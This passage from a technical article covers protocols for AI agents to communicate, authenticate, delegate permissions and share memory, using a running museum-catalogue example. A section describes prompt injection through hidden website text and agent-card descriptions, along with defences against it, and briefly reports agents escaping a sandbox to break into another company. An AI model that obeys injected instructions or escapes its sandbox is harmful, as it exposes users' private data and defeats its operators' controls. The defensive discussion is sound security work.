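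The revision also begins to phase out an older way for information to pass between servers. A feature called sampling lets an MCP server request text from the client's model, and request that the model's input include context from all the other connected servers. The change list from Model Context Protocol (2026) deprecates both the feature and that option. Both will keep working for at least a year, so a client that still supports them needs the same scrutiny as before.

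### What may be shared from a cache

MCP servers must now attach two caching fields to some responses, including lists of tools and the contents of documents. One gives how many milliseconds a client may treat the response as fresh. The other, `cacheScope`, is either "public" or "private" and indicates whether the response may be shared between users.

Suppose several museums reach one Model Context Protocol (MCP) server through a gateway that caches responses. The list of tools is the same for every museum, so the server can mark it public, and the gateway can give one museum the copy it saved for another. The server should mark a donor's record private because, according to MCP's *Enum CacheScope*, a shared cache must not serve a private response to a different user.

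Unlike the KV caches in the earlier sections, this cache holds finished responses, so a mistake could expose an entire document. If a developer marked donor records as public, and two museums each requested "donor 17", the gateway could treat these as the same request and send the second museum the first museum's donor record.

At least some of MCP's official software defaults to the safer setting. Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, which documents the Python version, gives the default as private with a lifetime of zero. It also states that the fields are only a declaration and that clients choose whether to honour them. The server therefore can't enforce the boundary itself.

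### Where these standards came from

In the 1990s, researchers designed languages that software agents could use to send messages to each other. The best known, KQML and FIPA-ACL, labelled each message with the act it performed, such as asking a question or making a request. Both languages formally defined these labels in terms of the agents' beliefs and intentions.

To understand the content as well, both sides needed the same ontology, a formal description of the concepts in a subject and how they relate. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 18 agent protocols, argues that these hand-built ontologies made the older languages rigid and hard to scale. The newer standards can be much simpler in large part because a language model can read a plain description instead.

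Google launched A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. IBM's competing standard, the Agent Communication Protocol, merged into A2A in August 2025. On 17 August 2026, A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, a part of the Linux Foundation that also hosts MCP. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reports that the Agentic AI Foundation has grown from fewer than 40 members to more than 250 since December 2025, and that its backers include Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI.

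It is harder to tell how much organisations use A2A, because they can announce support for it without sending any messages. More than 100 companies supported it in June 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Linux Foundation launches Agent2Agent, a protocol that enables agentic AI interoperability*, and the Linux Foundation now puts the figure at over 150 organisations.

Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) also lists some live uses. Huawei has made A2A the standard link between Celia, the assistant in its operating system, and agents inside apps. Tencent's WeChat is connecting to phone assistants in the same way, so that a user can start a call or send a message through the assistant. These examples are much better evidence of use than a list of supporters, but they come from the organisation that promotes the standard, which gives no traffic figures.

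The public listing for a Go library by A2A Project (2026) shows that 15 other packages import its April 2026 version. The count excludes private code, newer versions and other programming languages, so it is only weak evidence of overall adoption.

Some operators haven't moved to version 1.0 of A2A. Emergence AI reports that its reference agents still serve version 0.3, and Vectara's *A2A Protocol* also documents 0.3 addresses. A client that supports only 1.0 might fail to connect to either, even though its developer and both operators could truthfully claim to support A2A.

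The published figures for MCP are larger. Its main software libraries receive close to half a billion downloads a month, though this overstates the number of developers because automated systems often download the same library repeatedly. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* reports that Claude's directory has over 950 MCP servers, which millions of people use every day. None of the MCP or A2A figures measures how often one company's agent finishes a job for another's.

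### Understanding the message

A common protocol lets two agents exchange messages, but the receiving agent can still misinterpret a valid message.

Suppose A has typed the first 200 cards and sends them to B for checking. One record gives an object's acquisition date as "03/04/1926". The museum writes the day first, so this means 3 April. B assumes that the month comes first, converts the date to 4 March 1926 and returns the record in an artifact. The JSON is valid, the date is a real date, and the task ends as COMPLETED without any error from A2A.

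A stricter date format would prevent this mistake. A2A already requires one for its own timestamps, with the year first, but it doesn't restrict how the sender writes dates in the content.

Other misunderstandings can occur in any format, because two systems can accept the same value as valid but interpret it differently. A may mark a card as "complete" to mean that somebody has typed it. B may take the word to mean that somebody has also compared the entry with the original card, and so skip the check that the museum wanted.

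Yuan and colleagues divide communication into three layers. The communication layer delivers the message, the syntactic layer gives it a structure that both systems can read, and the semantic layer ensures that both interpret it the same way. They find that current protocols handle the first two increasingly well but offer little help with the third, so developers have to deal with meaning in prompts and custom code. They must repeat this work for each new system they connect to, which a common standard was partly supposed to prevent.

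Their example is the instruction "Book a flight to Springfield". A human travel agent would ask which Springfield the customer meant, but they argue that current protocols have no built-in way to ask.

This seems too strong for A2A, which has a standard way for an agent to ask for more information. In an example in its specification, a client asks an agent to book a flight, and the agent moves the task to INPUT_REQUIRED and asks where the customer wants to fly from and to. Any competent agent would notice that the cities are missing. But "Springfield" and "03/04/1926" look like complete answers, and an agent that doesn't see that they are ambiguous has no reason to ask about them.

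The survey compares protocol designs, so it doesn't show how often working agents misread each other. Better models may catch more ambiguities without any change to the protocol, but they would still lack facts that only the other side has, such as the museum's habit of writing the day before the month.

A2A lets developers agree on some meanings in advance through extensions. Each extension has its own identifier and can define what particular fields mean. A group of museums could publish an extension for catalogue records that specifies the date format and what "complete" means. Like the older ontologies, these shared definitions have to be maintained, but they only cover the fields where a mistake would matter.

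A2A has no state in which A confirms that B has understood the request, or that the finished work is what the museum wanted. COMPLETED records only B's judgement that the task is done. A can use the existing states to add a check by asking B to restate the job before starting, then wait in INPUT_REQUIRED until A approves. This adds an extra exchange, and it works only if B restates the request in its own terms. If B repeats "03/04/1926", A can't tell how B read the date, but if B writes "4 March 1926", A can correct the mistake before B changes the other 199 cards.

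## Proving who is sending and limiting what is shared

When A's request for a work plan arrives, B's server can't identify the sender from the text. Before B acts, its operator needs to know four things, and no single technology establishes all of them: which system is calling, which user it is acting for, what that user has authorised, and whether the content can be trusted.

### What each technology proves

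The A2A Project requires agents in production to use encrypted connections. The usual method is TLS, which secures "https" web addresses. B's server presents a certificate that links its encryption key to its domain name, and A should check it before sending anything. The check confirms that A has reached B's domain, and the connection then prevents anyone on the network from reading or changing the message. TLS identifies A to B only if A also presents a certificate, an arrangement called mutual TLS.

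OAuth is a standard that lets a user give one service limited access to her data at another without sharing her password. As *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes it, the user approves a request, and an authorisation server then issues a token that records her consent, what it covers and how long it lasts.

B's operator can also sign its agent card. The signing software first puts the card into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no extra spaces, so that programs that format the same card differently still sign the same bytes. A's software then checks the signature with B's public key. Ghumare warns of shadowing, in which someone copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address where clients send work. A signature exposes the change if A already knows B's key. But a card can link to the key that verifies it, so a forger could sign the copy with their own key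 and link to that. A therefore has to check whose key it is as well as whether the signature is valid.

A decentralised identifier (DID) is a name that others can look up to find an agent's public keys, without depending on one central issuer. It can come with a verifiable credential, a signed statement about the agent. AGNTCY, a project that builds open infrastructure for agents, issues credentials called agent badges, which can contain an entire A2A card. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) explains that checking a badge establishes where it came from, but that trusting its issuer is a separate decision.

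| Technology | Which system? | Which user? | What authority? | Can the content be trusted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLS | The server's domain, and the client if it has a certificate | No | No | Shows only that nobody changed it on the way |
| OAuth token | The client, if the token is tied to the client's key | The user who approved | What the token allows, and until when | No |
| Signed agent card | The holder of the signing key | No | No, though the card can list what each skill requires | Shows only that nobody changed the card |
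| DID with a credential | The holder of the key, and who vouches for it | Not usually | Only if the issuer includes it | No |

### Reading one project for an hour

Suppose the user now works mainly in B and wants it to read the catalogue project stored in A. B should see only that project, and only for an hour. If she gave B her password, A couldn't tell B's requests from hers, and B could open everything in her account.

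With OAuth, B's software sends her to A's login page with a request to read one project. A's operator has to know which client is asking. Traditionally, B's operator registers with A's operator in advance, which takes a lot of work if every agent must register with every partner. A newer method lets B identify itself with a web address where A's server can find B's details and public keys. AGNTCY notes that this method is still a draft, but MCP already recommends it when the two sides haven't already registered.

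A shows the user what B wants. If she agrees, A sends B a short-lived code, which B exchanges for a token. If she has left her desk, the login service can send the approval request to her phone instead, as *AI Identity* (2026) describes.

The token might contain the following fields, adapted from an example by AGNTCY:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.assistant-a.example",
  "aud": "https://projects.assistant-a.example",
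  "sub": "user-4821",
  "act": {"sub": "https://assistant-b.example/client"},
  "iat": 1803895200,
  "exp": 1803898800,
  "cnf": {"jkt": "fingerprint-of-B's-public-key"},
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "project_access",
    "actions": ["read"],
    "locations": ["https://projects.assistant-a.example/card-catalogue"]
  }]
}
```

The first two fields name the server that issued the token and the server that may accept it. `sub` identifies the user and `act` identifies B, so A can see that B is acting for her. The two times, given in seconds, are 10:00 and 11:00 on 1 March 2027. A's login server signs the whole token, so B can't change "read" to "write" without invalidating the signature.

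Each time B asks for something, A's project server checks that:

- its own login server signed the token, for use at this server
- the token has not expired
- B holds the private key that matches the fingerprint, which makes a stolen token useless on its own
- the request is to read, and the project is the one in the token
- the user herself still has access to the project.

The last check is necessary because OAuth limits what B may do for the user but doesn't define what she is allowed to do.

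B also verifies A's certificate and confirms that the login response came from the server it contacted. The Model Context Protocol now requires clients to check the issuer when the response includes one, because a single client often connects to many servers and an attacker could make it confuse one login server with another.

At 10:20 the user withdraws permission in A's settings. If A's project server checks only the signature and expiry time, B can keep reading until 11:00. If it also looks up the permission on every request, B's next request fails. AGNTCY's access control for tools works the second way, so an administrator's change can take effect at the next call.

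A's operator could also issue shorter-lived tokens. With five-minute tokens, B would lose access within five minutes of a withdrawal, but it would need 12 of them to cover the hour. B would get each new one by presenting a refresh token, which is a longer-lived credential. A would have to cancel the refresh token when access is withdrawn, and stop accepting it after an hour to enforce the one-hour limit.

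Withdrawal only stops new reads. B may already have copied the project, and the next section covers the deletion of copies.

### When B passes the work on

If B wants a third agent, C, to check the dates, it can exchange its token for a new one that names the user, B and C. Both *HDP* (2026) and *Bounded Agents* (2026) describe how one `act` field can contain another, which records the original chain of authorisation if the issuing server fills it in. *AIP* (2026), which proposes a different system, claims that such an exchange leaves no record of this chain, which seems too strong.

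Even with the chain recorded, C could receive B's permission to read the whole project when it needs only the dates. *Bounded Agents* argues that permissions should narrow each time an agent delegates work, and that standard tokens don't enforce this. In OAuth, only the authorisation server can narrow a token. A macaroon, another kind of token, lets its holder add restrictions, so B could limit C to the date field without going back to A's server.

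Permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. A token that lets an agent read documents and send email also lets it email the documents to a stranger. *Bounded Agents* proposes recording what the agent does in a session and refusing prohibited combinations of actions.

Withdrawing access also becomes harder. If two curators have each authorised C and one withdraws, C should keep only the access the other gave. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) reviews a system called VERA that treats permissions as a graph and keeps a shared agent available while at least one independent path to it remains.

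An agent can also gain access to new resources through the data it receives. In an example from the A2A specification, an agent returns an image as a link with an access token in the address. If the catalogue project contained such a link, B might be able to open a file that the user never saw on the approval screen. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) therefore adds a check when a permitted call returns a new resource.

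If C lacks permission, it can move its A2A task to AUTH_REQUIRED. B can then pause its own task in the same way, and the request travels back until it reaches someone who can decide. The specification doesn't define what the approval covers, how long it lasts or how to withdraw it. It recommends sending the credential directly to C, because otherwise every agent in the chain could read it.

AGNTCY wants to fill this gap with a token tied to a single task, but it doesn't issue such tokens yet. A2A messages also don't name the requested skill, so B has to infer the job from the text, and access-control software has no name to check against a list of permitted operations. AGNTCY proposes an extension in which the sender declares the operation. The declaration could only reduce the sender's permissions, since otherwise an agent could gain a permission just by claiming it.

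### Credentials for webhooks

With a webhook, B contacts A, so A has to check that an update comes from B. A sets a secret when it registers the web address, and B includes the secret in every update. Ghumare recommends using a different secret for each webhook, so that one leak doesn't expose the others, and changing the secrets regularly.

B needs protection from A too, because a malicious client could register an address inside B's network and make B's server send requests there. Ghumare lists the private address ranges B should refuse for this reason.

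Knowing a task's ID shouldn't be enough to read the task. B should also give the same error for a task that doesn't exist and a task the caller isn't allowed to see. If the errors differ, a stranger can find valid IDs by making many guesses.

### Why a genuine message can still do harm

Suppose every check succeeds, and A sends B a project summary that includes text from a dealer's website. Somebody has hidden a sentence on that site telling AI assistants to reveal private files, and A has copied it without detecting it. B's model reads the sentence along with everything else in its context and may follow it, which is known as prompt injection.

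The signature proves only that A sent the message, so B may still follow harmful instructions inside it. The access token doesn't help either if B is allowed to take the harmful action. Ordinary software can keep commands and data separate, but a language model reads both as one sequence. Training can make the model less likely to obey instructions in the data, but doesn't guarantee that it won't.

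Agent cards can also carry injected text into A's context. Ghumare reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks has described such injection through the cards' descriptions and example prompts.

Kong, Lin and colleagues (2025) experimentally attacked both MCP and A2A in *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication*. The attacks succeeded, and the researchers concluded that an attacker could severely damage users' systems and privacy with little effort. The experiments were meant to illustrate the new risks, so they are better evidence that these attacks are possible than of how often they would succeed against a well-defended service.

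They also predate A2A 1.0 and MCP's 2026 revision. Stronger authentication in the newer versions may stop some impostors, but a model can still follow harmful instructions that a genuine sender passes on.

### Limiting the damage

B's software can mark A's text as quoted material and tell the model to treat it only as information. This is easy to add, but it works only if the model follows that instruction instead of any instructions injected into A's text.

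A safer approach is to limit what B can do if its model is fooled. B doesn't need to send email or read other projects for the catalogue plan, so its operator can remove the tools that do these things for that task. An injected instruction could then spoil the plan but couldn't make B email the project to anyone. B's reply to A could still leak any private information in B's context, so the operator should limit that information too.

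The operator can require human approval for actions that B does need. AGNTCY's system can pause a call to a sensitive tool and send a notification to someone's device, showing the calling agent, the agent being called and the requested tool. The person also needs to know the reason for the call, so AGNTCY proposes linking the notification to A2A's AUTH_REQUIRED state, which would show the original goal next to the requested action. SUDP, a proposal in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, ties the approval to a standard description of the operation, which should make it harder for an agent to get approval for one action and use it for another. Neither method helps much if people approve every request without reading it.

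Few measurements support these recommendations. AGNTCY has released its badges and tool-level controls but gives no figures for how many attacks they stop. Its argument for task-limited permissions partly cites the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But according to AGNTCY's account, the agents escaped their sandbox through a previously unknown software flaw. Narrower permissions would limit what agents could do with the credentials they held, but wouldn't fix that flaw.

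### What InterSAGE would add

*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) proposes identity and permission checks that A2A, MCP and other protocols could carry in their existing messages.

Each agent would have an identity card signed by a Global Agent Registry. The card links the agent to its developer, its code, its operator and the setting it runs in, so someone who steals the operator's login can't present different code as the same agent. The card also sets the maximum permissions the agent can ever have. If the agent advertises a skill or tool, it must show a signed credential from the skill's author or the tool's provider.

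When A contacts B, the two exchange signed random numbers to prove that they hold their private keys. They then calculate the permissions for the session:

S_session = S_policy ∩ (S_A ∩ S_B)

S_A and S_B are the full sets of permissions that A and B can each have, S_policy is the set that B's own rules allow A, and ∩ keeps only the permissions that two sets share. Suppose A may read projects, edit projects and search the web, while B may read projects, search the web and send email. Both may read projects and search the web. If B's rules allow A only to read projects, the session permits only that. A mistake in B's rules could also let A search the web, but it couldn't let A send email.

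This formula prevents A from using B to get around A's limits, but it may be too strict for ordinary delegation. People often send work to another agent because it can do something theirs can't. If only B may update the museum's database, the formula excludes that permission even when the user wants B to make the update.

An agent that creates a helper could give it only some of the agent's own permissions, and only until the agent's card expires. Cancelling the agent's card would also cancel every card below it. Each agent would also keep a signed log in which every entry includes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the entry before it, so an old entry that had been changed would no longer match the hash in the next one.

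InterSAGE is still a design outline. Zou and colleagues call their work a positioning paper, meant to guide later protocol specifications. They say they prove InterSAGE's security properties, but they leave formal verification, speed tests, implementation details and adversarial testing to later work. They compare InterSAGE with other systems only on design.

The exchange of random numbers shows why formal verification matters. Usually, each side signs a number that the other has just chosen, which proves that the reply is new. In InterSAGE's description, each side signs its own number instead. An attacker who recorded one of B's old replies might be able to reuse it, unless A could recognise it as old. The numbers are meant to work only once, but the listed steps don't show how A would enforce this for a number that B chose. The two agents also compute a "shared secret" entirely from the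 numbers and signatures they exchange, so anyone who could read the exchange could compute it too. TLS would hide the exchange, but the design would then depend on TLS for secrecy.

Even a corrected version would not stop prompt injection that misuses an agent's permitted actions, which Zou and colleagues put outside its scope. It would also depend heavily on the registry, because anyone who stole the registry's main key could create identity cards that every other agent would accept.

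### Sending less, and recording where it came from

InterSAGE shows B all the details on A's identity card, even if B only needs to know that A has a particular permission. Zou and colleagues suggest that a later version could use zero-knowledge proofs, which let A prove one fact without revealing the others.

The same principle, called data minimisation, applies to the content of a message. A should send B only what the task requires, because nobody can trick B into revealing something it never received.

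Suppose A wants B to check that the museum acquired each object after somebody made it. A's full record for card 17 is:

```json
{
  "card": 17,
  "object": "Brass ship's compass",
  "made": 1910,
  "acquired": "03/04/1926",
  "donor": "Margaret Ellis",
  "donorAddress": "12 Harbour Street",
  "insuredValue": 1800,
  "note": "Given by Mrs Ellis in memory of her brother"
}
```

After filtering, the main part of the message to B is:

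```json
{
  "parts": [{
    "data": {
      "card": 17,
      "object": "Brass ship's compass",
      "made": 1910,
      "acquired": "1926-04-03"
    }
  }],
  "extensions": ["https://museum.example/provenance/v1"],
  "metadata": {
    "https://museum.example/provenance/v1": {
      "source": "Paper catalogue, card 17",
      "recordedBy": "Assistant A",
      "recordedAt": "2027-03-01T09:12:00Z",
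      "changes": ["date rewritten with year first", "4 fields removed"]
    }
  }
}
```

A's software should share only fields on a permitted list, instead of deleting fields known to be private. If the museum later adds a field for donors' phone numbers, the filter will leave it out by default. The filter also removes the whole note field, which isn't labelled as personal but contains the donor's name. The card number stays so that A can match B's answer to the full record.

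The metadata is a provenance record, which describes where the information came from and what has happened to it since. Here B can see from it that A rewrote the date, so if the date looks wrong, somebody can compare it with the paper card. The museum's extension is invented for this example, but the A2A specification shows a similar one that attaches sources to an agent's finished work, with the title and web address of each source and the passage the agent relied on.

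A provenance record is only a claim by whoever wrote it. If A signed this one, B could confirm that A made the claim and that nobody had changed it, but A might still have misread the card.

Provenance can also reveal what the filter removed. If A listed its source as "Ellis gift.pdf", B would learn the donor's name. Even a hash of the original record could leak the removed details, because B could guess them, hash each guess and look for a match. It is safer to keep the detailed history in A's own logs and send B a reference to it. MCP's 2026 revision sets standard names for the identifiers that follow a request from one system to the next, so operators can match their log entries without copying the full record into the message.

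## Shared stores and the transfer of saved memory

A message reaches B only if B's operator runs a server that can accept it. With a shared store, the two assistants don't have to run at the same time, because the text stays in the store until B needs it.

Suppose the museum rents a store and connects both assistants to it. The user tells A that she has ruled out scanning, and the information reaches B in five steps:

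1. A's model calls a tool with the text it wants to save.
2. The store checks A's credential, saves the text as a record and adds it to an index, which lets software find records without reading them all.
3. Two weeks later the user asks B whether somebody could photograph the cards, and B's software sends the store a query.
4. The store checks B's credential and returns the records that match.
5. B's software puts the returned text into the context, where B's model reads it along with her question.

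A record that B never retrieves has no effect on B's answers, so a lot depends on how the store searches.

### Files, databases and embeddings

Plain files are the simplest kind of store. OpenClaw, a widely used agent system, keeps long-term memory and daily logs in two layers of Markdown files, according to *CrabOS* (2026). Markdown is ordinary text with a few formatting marks, so the user can open and correct the files herself. If a file is short, B can read all of it in every conversation. A file of 40,000 characters would take up about 10,000 tokens each time, and once a file grows too long for this, B has to search it for particular words instead. A search for "photograph" would miss a note that only mentions scanning.

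A database holds facts in named fields. B can retrieve just the deadline of the card catalogue if somebody has created a field for deadlines, but there may well be no field for a detail such as faint ink.

The third method searches by meaning. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and training makes the lists similar for texts with similar meanings. The store computes an embedding for each record when it saves the record, and another for each query. It then returns the records whose embeddings are closest to the query's, usually measured by cosine similarity:

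sim(q, r) = (q · r) / (|q| |r|)

Here q · r is found by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results, and |q| and |r| are the lengths of the lists when treated as arrows. Two arrows that point the same way score 1. Real embeddings often have a thousand numbers or more, but this example uses three invented numbers for each. The query is "Could we photograph the cards?", and its embedding is (0.8, 0.2, 0.5).

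| Record | Embedding | Similarity to the query |
|---|---|---|
| No scanning, because the ink is too faint | (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) | 0.98 |
| Everything must be in the database by 14 March | (0.1, 0.9, 0.4) | 0.48 |
| Mrs Ellis prefers phone calls | (−0.2, 0.4, 0.9) | 0.38 |

If the store returns only the best match, B gets the sentence about the ink but not the deadline, and can warn the user that photographs may have the same problem. The numbers stay in the store, and B's model receives only text.

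This kind of search often fails to find the necessary evidence. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, wrote 48 artificial histories with 160 questions each, and used random codes as answers so that no model could know them from training. The eight closest passages returned for each question contained the necessary evidence only about 60% of the time. The search was basic, with no keyword matching or second ranking step, so a better one would probably find the evidence much more often.

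Embeddings from different models can't share an index, even if they are the same length. When Goyal and Ray upgraded an embedding model to its next version, accuracy rose by 11.9 percentage points if they recomputed every embedding, but by only 5 points if they recomputed half, and in that case the system gave no error. A's and B's operators may well use different embedding models, so a store that serves both should compute all the embeddings itself and exchange only text with the assistants.

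### Reading another model's notes

Even if B finds the right record, A's model may have written it badly. Goyal and Ray tested this with two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, by having each answer questions from memory the other had written. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| What the store holds | Llama reads | Qwen reads |
|---|---|---|
| The full history, all of it in the context | 71% | 91% |
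| Passages of the history, found by embedding | 53% | 56% |
| Notes the reader wrote itself | 38% | 47% |
| Notes the other model wrote | 48% | 34% |
| Fixed fields the reader filled in itself | 85% | 99% |
| Fixed fields the other model filled in | 84% | 99% |

Llama did better with Qwen's notes than with its own, and Qwen did worse with Llama's, probably because Qwen's notes were better. In an earlier check, Qwen's notes kept 86% of the evidence that the questions required, while Llama's kept 65%. Rewriting notes in the reader's own style recovered none of the lost performance in a partial test, so wording doesn't seem to have been the main problem.

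The fixed fields transferred almost perfectly, but Goyal and Ray had designed them around the same events that the questions covered. The museum can't know in advance everything it will need to ask. Larger models might also take more complete notes.

Notes written by one model can help a model from another company. In *Voice Memory for Agentic Speech Recognition* (2026), Claude corrected speech transcripts using notes that a MiniMax model had written, and the word error rate fell from 6.68% to 6.08%.

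### Importing memory into Claude and Gemini

By March 2026, both Anthropic and Google let users import saved memory from a competitor's service. Users transfer the text themselves. Android Authority reports that Gemini's import feature does not connect directly to other assistants.

Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* gives the user a prompt to paste into her old assistant. The prompt requests every stored memory and anything else the assistant has learned about her, in her own words where possible, with each entry in the form "[date saved, if available] - memory content". She then pastes the answer into Claude's settings, and Claude extracts the key information and saves it as separate entries that she can review.

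The blogger DeepakNess (2026) ran this prompt in Gemini and got lines such as "[2026-03-01] - You use a Mac for your work." For the museum, A might produce:

```
[2027-02-26] - You are moving 4,000 catalogue cards into a database.
[2027-02-26] - The work must be finished by 14 March.
```

The old assistant is prompted to omit nothing and to confirm that its list is complete, but that confirmation comes from the same model that wrote the list. Claude may also drop some of the listed items, because its memory focuses on work and may not keep unrelated personal details. Anthropic calls the feature experimental and warns that imports sometimes fail.

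Google offers a similar import of a written summary and, separately, an import of full chat history. To import her history, the user downloads her data from ChatGPT or Claude and uploads the .zip file to Gemini, where she can search and continue her old conversations (Google, *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*). Sanglaji (2026), in *Make the switch*, gives the example of a user who once compared hotels in Barcelona. Gemini could find the neighbourhood she chose, which a summary of her preferences would probably leave out.

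| | Summary by the old assistant | Full chat history |
|---|---|---|
| Who offers the import | Anthropic and Google | Google |
| What the user copies | Whatever the old model lists when asked | The conversations in the old service's export file |
| What may be lost | Details the old model omits or the new service doesn't keep | Anything outside the export, such as temporary chats |
| Size limit | What fits in one reply and one text box | 5 GB per file, five files a day |
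| Time | Anthropic advertises under a minute, with the new memory visible "shortly after" | Up to a day |
| Later changes | Need another import | Need another download and upload |

A few business customers still have an older version of Claude's memory, where the update can take 24 hours.

She can get a summary without the old operator's help, since any assistant that can answer a question can write one. Transferring the chat history preserves the reason for every decision, but it also copies everything else she typed, including other people's details. Google stores imported chats in her account activity and uses them to improve its services, including training its models. She may have turned training off at the old company, so she should check Google's setting before uploading.

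To use either of Google's imports, users must be 18 or over and have a personal account. Google launched the imports on 26 March 2026 outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and has since extended them to UK users, according to its *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*.

It makes sense to keep the full history where possible, even when importing only a summary. Goyal and Ray tried to repair poor notes for a new model. Using only the notes, they never restored 90% of the accuracy the new model reached with its own notes. With the original history, they succeeded in 34 of 48 cases when Qwen did the repair, at a median cost of about $0.76. Llama succeeded in none because it ran out of output space each time.

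### A copy or a live store

An import is a copy made at one moment. If the user tells A on Tuesday that the deadline has moved to 21 March, B still has 14 March from Monday's import. With Google's chat import, she can upload a new export from A, which adds new conversations and overwrites those she imported before. Google doesn't explain what happens to messages she has since added to those chats in Gemini, so she should save anything important first.

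If both assistants use the same store through MCP, she only has to change the deadline once. A writes the new date, and B finds it at the next lookup. B's context may still contain the old date, so B has to read the record again before acting on it. A lookup adds little delay. In *memorywire*, Munirathinam (2026) measured a median of 38 milliseconds to save a fact and 41 to retrieve one, though the collection held only 100 facts.

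Companies already sell memory stores that several assistants can share. MemoryPlugin advertises one memory for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and more than 21 other tools. Each assistant's operator must allow outside connections, and the user must give each assistant an access token and trust another company with the stored contents.

Munirathinam points out that MCP has no standard operations for memory, so every store defines its own tools and record format. For example, the open-source memory system mem0 files records under a user, while Letta, also open source, files them under an agent, and moving records from one to the other requires a custom converter that may lose fields.

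Some systems keep separate copies and update them automatically. *MemOS* (2025) describes exports that run on a schedule or when a particular event happens, with permissions attached and private fields removed. The receiving system's copy is only as old as the last export.

### How two assistants lose a change

Once both assistants can write to the same record, one can erase the other's work without triggering an error. Suppose the catalogue's status record holds the deadline and the number of cards typed. The user tells A about the new deadline while B finishes entering 200 cards.

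| Time | What happens | Record in the store |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | A and B both read the record | 1,200 typed, due 14 March |
| 10:00:20 | A changes the date and saves the record | 1,200 typed, due 21 March |
| 10:00:40 | B changes the count and saves the record | 1,400 typed, due 14 March |

B restored the old deadline by accident because it saved the whole record, including the date it had read 40 seconds earlier. Database engineers call this a lost update. The problem is worse with plain files, because an assistant that saves an old copy of a notes file can undo every change made to the file in the meantime.

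A version number prevents it. The store adds 1 to the number at each change, and an assistant that wants to save must state which version it read. If the record was at version 7 when both read it, A's save succeeds and creates version 8. B's save then amounts to this database command:

```sql
UPDATE records
SET typed = 1400, due = '2027-03-14', version = 8
WHERE id = 'catalogue-status' AND version = 7;
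```

The record with that ID is no longer at version 7, so the command changes nothing and the store reports a conflict. B reads version 8, changes only the count and saves version 9, which has 1,400 cards typed and a deadline of 21 March. The store must compare the version and save the record in a single step, or both assistants could pass the check before either saves.

B also has to redo its calculation on the new record. If A had added 300 cards in the meantime, the count would be 1,500, and B's 200 should make it 1,700. Sending 1,400 again with the new version number would pass the check but leave A's 300 cards out of the count.

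Version numbers can't settle a real disagreement. If the user tells A 21 March and her colleague tells B 28 March, the store can only show that B tried to save from an out-of-date copy. B should ask one of them which date is right.

The same check is useful when a person approves changes. *memorywire* can hold a write until someone has reviewed how it differs from the current record. If the record changes before the reviewer approves the write, the approval is based on an outdated comparison, and checking the version number would detect the change.

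A single version counter works only with a single store. If A and B keep separate copies that both accept changes, each can create its own version 8. The owner then has to make one copy the main one or use software that finds records changed in both copies since the last synchronisation.

### A minimal record

A record that two companies' assistants can both use needs at least the following, plus an ID:

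```json
{
  "id": "catalogue-deadline",
  "content": "All cards must be in the database by 21 March 2027.",
  "owner": "museum-17",
  "source": {"statedBy": "user-4821", "recordedBy": "Assistant A"},
  "time": "2027-03-02T10:00:20Z",
  "version": 2,
  "permittedUses": ["catalogue planning"],
  "expires": "2027-04-30T00:00:00Z"
}
```

This record takes up less than 500 bytes. It holds one fact, so a change to the number of typed cards would go into another record and couldn't overwrite the deadline.

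- **Content** should make sense to a reader who never saw the conversation. "She said the 21st" would be useless to B.
- **Owner** decides who may change or delete the record, whichever assistant wrote it.
- **Source** separates what the user said from what an assistant concluded. An assistant called GAIA has instructions not to treat its own claims as evidence about the user, according to *A Life of Its Own* (2026). If A has saved injected text from a dealer's website, the source also helps the owner find and remove every record that came from there.
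- **Time** shows which of two conflicting facts is newer.
- **Version** prevents lost updates, as long as the store enforces it.
- **Permitted uses** tell B what it may do with the fact. The store can refuse a request that declares another purpose, but it can't control B after B has read the text.
- **Expiry** tells the store when to stop returning the record and delete it. Copies that B has made elsewhere will not expire with it.

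*memorywire* covers part of this. Its request to save a memory has fields for the content, the user, the source and an expiry time, with free-form metadata where the museum could put permitted uses. It also has a confidence score, which is useful for an assistant's guesses. The format is still a draft by one independent researcher. His software passed 68 of 80 checks across five storage systems and skipped the other 12 because the system being tested lacked the required feature.

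### What deletion has to reach

Suppose the user once told A the alarm code for the museum's storeroom and now wants it deleted. A may already have included the code in a summary of that day's work and later written a project profile from that summary. Deleting her original message would not delete the summary or the profile.

*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) shows how quickly such copies accumulate. In one run, a model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 turns of conversation. Other traces stay in storage, including old database pages, search indexes and backups. Leftover embeddings are also a risk, because software can largely reconstruct the text from them. Ameur and colleagues also found that version 2.2.1 of mem0 writes the old text of a deleted memory into a history table.

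In consumer services such as ChatGPT and Claude, saved memory can outlast the conversation it came from. Claude keeps memory entries after the user deletes the original conversation, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Claude's older memory system removed deleted conversations from its summary.

Asking the assistant to forget something doesn't work well. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave six memory systems 135 requests to forget, and no system fully succeeded with more than 1.5% of them. The test was strict, since a system had to store the fact, remove it when asked, resist attempts to extract it and keep unrelated memories. Some systems failed by deleting far too much. Other systems only lower a memory's rank over time, and *Always-On Agents* (2026) notes that the right query can still retrieve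 it.

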